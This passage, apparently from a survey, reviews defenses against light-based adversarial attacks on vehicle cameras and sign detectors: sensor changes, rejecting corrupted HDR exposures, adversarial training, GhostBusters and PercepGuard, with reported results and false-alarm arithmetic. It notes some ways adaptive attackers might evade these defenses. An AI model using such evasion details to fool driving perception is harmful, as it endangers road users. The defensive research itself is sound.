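The light-based results above also come from researchers' own tests. They don't show whether anyone has used these attacks maliciously on public roads. Confirming a case would require evidence of both the light and malicious intent. A crash report saying that a car missed a sign would not be enough, because recognition systems also miss signs when no one is attacking them.

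## Detecting and resisting light-based attacks

Defenses can act in the camera's optics and sensor, in the image signal processor (ISP), in the recognition model, or in software that checks the objects the model has identified. A high detection rate is most convincing if the researchers also tested an adaptive attacker, who knows the defense and designs the attack to evade it. A defense can also cause harm in ordinary traffic, for instance by delaying the image or rejecting a real sign.

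### Changes to the optics and the sensor

Some hardware changes remove the physical effect that an attack depends on. An attacker cannot restore that effect by computing a better pattern and has to switch to another kind of attack.

| Change | Should stop | Leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared filter | Infrared lamps and lasers | Everything in visible light |
| Global shutter | Stripes from flickering lamps and pulsed lasers | Still projections, phantoms, infrared patterns, flashes that differ between exposures or frames |
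| Random capture timing | Stripes that must stay in the same place from frame to frame | Still projections, phantoms, flicker computed for any starting time |
| Simultaneous HDR exposures | FLASH | All other attacks, including stripes if the sensor has a rolling shutter |

The table follows from how the attacks work, not from tests of modified cameras.

An infrared filter weakens infrared light but does not remove all of it. If it lets through 1% of the light, the attacker needs 100 times as much for the same effect. The filter also makes the camera perform worse in dim light. A security camera that lights the scene with an infrared lamp at night cannot use the filter then.

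A global shutter prevents the stripes that GhostStripe needs and that activate L-HAWK's printed patch. A longer exposure is a cheaper defense that blurs the stripes. GhostStripe's targeted attack never worked at an exposure of 1/250 second, but a car going 50 kilometers per hour travels about 5.6 centimeters in that time, which blurs nearby objects too.

Domeke and colleagues suggest shifting the start of each frame or exposure sequence by a small random amount. In the example camera from the section on rolling shutters, a 2-millisecond shift moves a lamp's stripes by 100 rows, the height of a distant sign. The 11-millisecond pause between frames leaves room for this shift. With random shifts, GhostStripe1 would probably do no better than the computed signal without timing control, which produced wrong labels that kept changing. Random timing would not hinder the flickering LEDs of Sayles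 and colleagues, because their signal already allows for any starting time.

FLASH would also still partly work against random timing, because its pulses would still fall unevenly across the exposures of many frames, though no longer in the same way each time. Domeke and colleagues did not test random timing, but they note that it requires changes to the camera's driver or firmware and may disturb systems that expect regular timing. They also suggest that a camera's own lamp could reduce the attacker's share of the light, depending on the hardware and the scene.

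### Leaving out a corrupted exposure

FLASH makes one exposure differ from the others, so an ISP can protect the picture by finding that exposure before fusion. Domeke and colleagues built a prototype that compares the brightness of each exposure with a reference, either a clean exposure or recent ones. If the difference is too large, the prototype gives that exposure zero or near-zero weight in the fusion. The remaining exposures still produce a picture, whereas discarding the whole frame would leave a gap in the video.

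The researchers tested the prototype on 756 simulated night-time cases with three exposures each, and corrupted only the long exposure. The prototype found the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases and rejected no clean exposures. The median deviation in the picture's brightness fell from 60.46% to 12.60%.

A real camera would have a harder task because it has no clean copy of the scene for comparison. It would have to rely on recent exposures, which may also be corrupted if the lamp has been flashing for a while. The prototype rejects at most one exposure, so an attacker who corrupts two would leave a bad one in the fusion. An attacker could also keep the added light just below the threshold. Domeke and colleagues didn't test either of these adaptive attacks.

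Rejecting the long exposure makes dark areas noisier. With exposures of 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds, it leaves 7.05 of the 57.05 milliseconds of total exposure time, or about an eighth. If most of the noise comes from the random arrival of photons, it becomes about 2.8 times as large relative to the signal.

The prototype also added a median delay of 108.85 milliseconds per fused image, long enough for a camera running at 30 frames per second to record three more frames. The code was not optimized, so a version built into an ISP might be much faster.

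There were no false rejections in simulated scenes, but this is weak evidence of what would happen on a busy street. Domeke and colleagues acknowledge that sudden harmless changes in lighting can also make exposures inconsistent. A turning car's headlights might do this, and so might an LED sign that pulses during one exposure but not another.

### Looking for a patch

SentiNet, the patch detector that SLAP evaded, first finds the part of the image that most influenced the classifier's answer and pastes it onto harmless images. A small sticker that changes the label of a stop sign will usually change the labels of these images too, which is how SentiNet detects it. As a control, SentiNet fills the same area with random noise or a checkerboard to see whether covering that much of the image is enough to confuse the classifier.

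Since SLAP's pattern covers the whole sign, SentiNet cuts out a large area, much as it would with an unaltered sign, and that area's effect on the other images looks normal. Lovisotto and colleagues found that SLAP's patterns evaded SentiNet in 93% to 100% of frames, depending on the classifier, the ambient light and the control pattern. (They report a sample of 100 frames, but 100 frames cannot give a rate such as 93.43%.) They did not design the patterns to evade SentiNet, so an attacker would not need to know about the defence.

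The researchers changed SentiNet in one respect, replacing its method for finding influential areas with a finer one because the original's results were too coarse.

### Random resizing and adversarial training

Lovisotto and colleagues also tested two defenses on the traffic sign classifiers GTSRB-CNN and LISA-CNN. Random resizing slightly changes the size and position of the sign before each classification. Adversarial training teaches the classifier to label altered images correctly. In simplified notation, the training minimizes

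ℓ(x) + 0.2 · ℓ(x + 0.2 · sign(g))

where ℓ(x) is the classifier's error on a training image x, and g lists how much that error rises as each pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction of change for each pixel. The second term is therefore the error on a copy of the image in which every pixel has moved in the harmful direction.

The table shows the share of frames in which the classifier did not report a stop sign. The rates without a defense are from the second, mostly higher set of SLAP results mentioned earlier.

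| Ambient light | GTSRB-CNN, no defense | GTSRB-CNN, random resizing | GTSRB-CNN, adversarial training | LISA-CNN, no defense | LISA-CNN, random resizing | LISA-CNN, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 100.0% | 99.6% | 20.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.1% |
| 180 lux | 90.5% | 90.0% | 23.6% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 0.9% |
| 300 lux | 56.5% | 86.8% | 48.2% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
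| 440 lux | 56.3% | 83.0% | 40.2% | 98.4% | 100.0% | 0.6% |
| 600 lux | 12.8% | 51.4% | 10.9% | 69.1% | 95.7% | 0.0% |

Random resizing did not help in dim light, probably because SLAP computes its patterns to work at many sizes and angles. In brighter light, it made both classifiers worse. Lovisotto and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variation in the original training.

Adversarial training did much better. The often-quoted claim that it stops up to 80% of attacks matches the results for GTSRB-CNN at 120 lux, while LISA-CNN resisted almost all of them. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell only slightly, from 98.47% to 98.08% for GTSRB-CNN and from 95.9% to 95.55% for LISA-CNN. The defense adds no delay because it changes only the training.

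However, the researchers had computed the patterns for the original classifiers, not the retrained ones, and SLAP's patterns often fail on a different model even when it has no defense. An adaptive attacker would compute a new pattern for the retrained classifier, which Lovisotto and colleagues note they did not test. The results are therefore good evidence that retraining works against an attacker with an outdated copy of the model, but weak evidence that it works against one with the current version.

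Adversarial training may also have reduced ordinary errors. The retrained GTSRB-CNN never missed the sign under the pattern made for YOLOv3 at 600 lux, while the original version made errors that probably had another cause.

### Cleaning up flashes from emergency lights

Caracetamol, the remedy that Feldman and colleagues propose for flashing emergency lights, runs two versions of the object detector in parallel. One has had extra training on night scenes with flashing lights, and it processes each frame after a neural network called a denoiser has removed the flare. The other is the original detector, which processes the unaltered frame. The system combines both sets of detections, so it keeps every detection the original detector would have made.

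Few suitable photographs existed, so the researchers added artificial flashes to about 27,500 night-time images. They tested the results on real videos of emergency vehicles from YouTube. The table gives the average confidence in the car for the extra training that worked best with the denoiser:

| Detector | Original | Denoiser only | Extra training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
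| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| SSD | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

With both the denoiser and the extra training, the share of detections with confidence above 0.5 rose from 51% to 100% for YOLOv3 and from 71% to 95% for Faster R-CNN. For SSD, it rose only from 47% to 56%. The denoiser on its own did not help any detector. For Faster R-CNN, nearly all of the gain came from the extra training.

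Four existing methods for removing flare lowered Faster R-CNN's average confidence from 0.63 without treatment to between 0.44 and 0.59. Three of them also took more than 40 milliseconds per image.

The evaluation used only confidence scores for cars, so it does not show whether the retrained detectors more often detect cars that are not there, for example in the glare of ordinary headlights or an LED sign. The denoiser was also trained on about 1,000 images from the same YouTube collection as the test videos, which may have inflated the results.

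On one of the two graphics cards tested, the denoiser added 5 milliseconds to the 21 that YOLOv3 needs per frame. The total of 26 milliseconds allows 38 frames per second, but it excludes the original detector, which Caracetamol also has to run. If one processor ran both detectors in turn, each frame would take about 47 milliseconds, reducing the rate to 21 frames per second. Running them in parallel would avoid this delay but require more computing power.

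Feldman and colleagues did not test an adaptive attacker. They argue that nobody can apply an adversarial perturbation to emergency lights. This argument is unconvincing, because an attacker can choose the lamp's color, brightness and flash pattern, and other researchers have computed harmful flicker patterns for LEDs.

### GhostBusters and the signs of a phantom

An object detector recognizes a phantom correctly, so making it more accurate does not help. Nassi and colleagues therefore built GhostBusters, which examines each detected road sign and decides whether it is real. It consists of four small neural networks, each of which receives different information:

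| Network | Input | What can give a phantom away |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The area around the sign, with the sign masked out | A sign in the middle of the road or in the sky |
| Surface | The sign in full color | Bricks or leaves showing through |
| Light | The highest of the red, green and blue values at each pixel | Unusual brightness |
| Depth | The movement of each part of the picture between frames | A sign that moves exactly like the wall behind it |

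Nassi and colleagues used four separate networks, with a fifth to combine their results, because a single network would rely mainly on the most obvious clue, such as brightness, and fail when that clue is missing.

The depth network uses the fact that near objects grow faster in the picture than distant ones. When a car moves forward by a distance Δ, an object at distance Z grows by the factor

Z / (Z − Δ)

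After the car moves 1 meter, a sign that was 20 meters away looks 5.3% larger, while a wall that was 40 meters away looks 2.6% larger. A sign projected onto the wall also looks 2.6% larger. A real sign mounted flat on the wall would grow by the same amount, so the other networks have to distinguish it from the projection.

For training and testing, the researchers filmed real signs on city streets at night and phantoms projected onto nine surfaces. With the threshold set so that GhostBusters rejected no real signs, it detected 99.4% of the phantoms. A single network trained for the same task detected 97.6%. Checking a sign took 1.2 milliseconds on a graphics card. Across seven road sign detectors, GhostBusters reduced the phantoms' average success rate from about 90% to less than 1%.

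The false alarm rate of zero results from how the researchers chose the threshold. Even if all 5,108 test images had shown real signs, finding no false alarms would still be compatible with a true rate of about 0.06%. False alarms also matter more here than in many other detectors, because one would make a car that relies on GhostBusters ignore a real stop sign.

Nassi and colleagues considered an adaptive attacker by trying eight white-box attacks on the networks. Under these attacks, the combination was more accurate than the individual networks by over 50% on average. The attacker also has little control over how a projection moves in the picture or what lies around it. This evidence is better than most defenses have, but it does not show how well a specially designed phantom would work when projected onto a real wall.

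The training data for GhostBusters included projected phantoms but none shown on screens. A billboard's smooth surface also removes one of the clues the detector uses. Electronic speed limit signs are real but give off their own light, so GhostBusters might mistake them for phantoms. Nassi and colleagues give no separate results for these signs. Headlights help when they wash out the details of a projection, but they also brighten real signs.

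GhostBusters checks only the signs that a detector has found, so it has nothing to check when a pattern like SLAP's hides a stop sign from the detector.

### Comparing a label with how the object moves

Software can also look for contradictions between frames. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) introduced PercepGuard, which follows the box around an object over time. A neural network predicts the object's class from the sequence of boxes alone. If the detector labels something a person but its box moves and changes size like a car's, PercepGuard raises an alarm. In real-world tests with displayed and projected adversarial patches, it detected 96% of attacks on average.

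PercepGuard has done less well in tests by other groups. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) tested it on 147 sequences in which an attack made a detector label cars as pedestrians. PercepGuard's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.781 out of 1. The paper's own defense scored 0.812 to 0.834.

Attacks that do not change an object's label are much harder for PercepGuard to detect. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that slightly shifts the boxes around objects, which PercepGuard detected in 4 of 400 scenes. *FlyTrap* (2025) attacks systems that track a target with a camera, and PercepGuard detected one version of the attack only 2.8% of the time. Neither attack used projected light, but a screen attack like ControlLoc, which moves a car's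 box without changing its label, might escape detection for the same reason.

PercepGuard is also poorly suited to traffic signs. Stop signs and speed limit signs both stand still and appear to grow in the same way as a car approaches, so the movement of the bounding box cannot reveal that one has been mislabeled as the other. A phantom sign on a billboard also appears to grow like a real one.

According to *FlyTrap*, PercepGuard had a false alarm rate of 5.0% on driving videos in its original evaluation. If this rate applies to each tracked object, a car that passes 100 objects would get about five false alarms. PercepGuard also needs several frames before it can judge an object's movement, which delays any response to an attack.

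*VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) also checks the parts of an object, for example by testing whether a person's pose changes plausibly. In tests, adaptive attackers needed perturbations 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on object trackers. This would be a serious obstacle for projector attacks, where producing enough light is already difficult.

A projector aimed into a camera's lens creates ghosts, which are faint images caused by reflections between the lens elements. *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* describes a method that checks whether a ghost overlaps a detected object. The sun and headlights can also cause ghosts, so the method uses consistency over time to remove false alarms. At the threshold where the rates of missed attacks and false alarms were equal, both were at most 5%.

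A car with several cameras can compare their views. *AD²* (2026) proposes a trained model that checks for disagreements between overlapping cameras and between successive frames. This should help detect a laser aimed into one lens, because the other cameras do not record the same stripe. A pattern projected onto a sign appears in every camera that records the sign, so the comparison reveals little.

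Some checks work on only one kind of light source. The detector in *Invisible Reflections* relies on the physical properties of laser reflections, so an attacker might avoid it with an infrared flashlight like the one Zimmer and colleagues used.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even a low false alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Let π be the share of signs that are phantoms, d the share of phantoms the defense detects, and a the share of real signs it rejects. The share of alarms that are correct is then

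π · d / (π · d + (1 − π) · a)

Suppose one sign in a million is a phantom, and GhostBusters detects 99.4% of phantoms but also rejects 0.06% of real signs, the highest rate discussed above. Only about one alarm in 600 would be correct, so a car that ignored every rejected sign would ignore about 600 real signs for each phantom it avoided. With a false alarm rate of 5%, as reported for PercepGuard, and a detection rate of 96%, about one alarm in 52,000 would be correct.

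How a car responds when its detector raises an alarm matters as much as the detection rate. After a false alarm, slowing down or alerting the driver does less harm than ignoring a stop sign or braking hard. But an attacker who knows that cars slow down after an alarm can trigger one, for example with an obvious projection, and slow traffic without fooling the recognition model.
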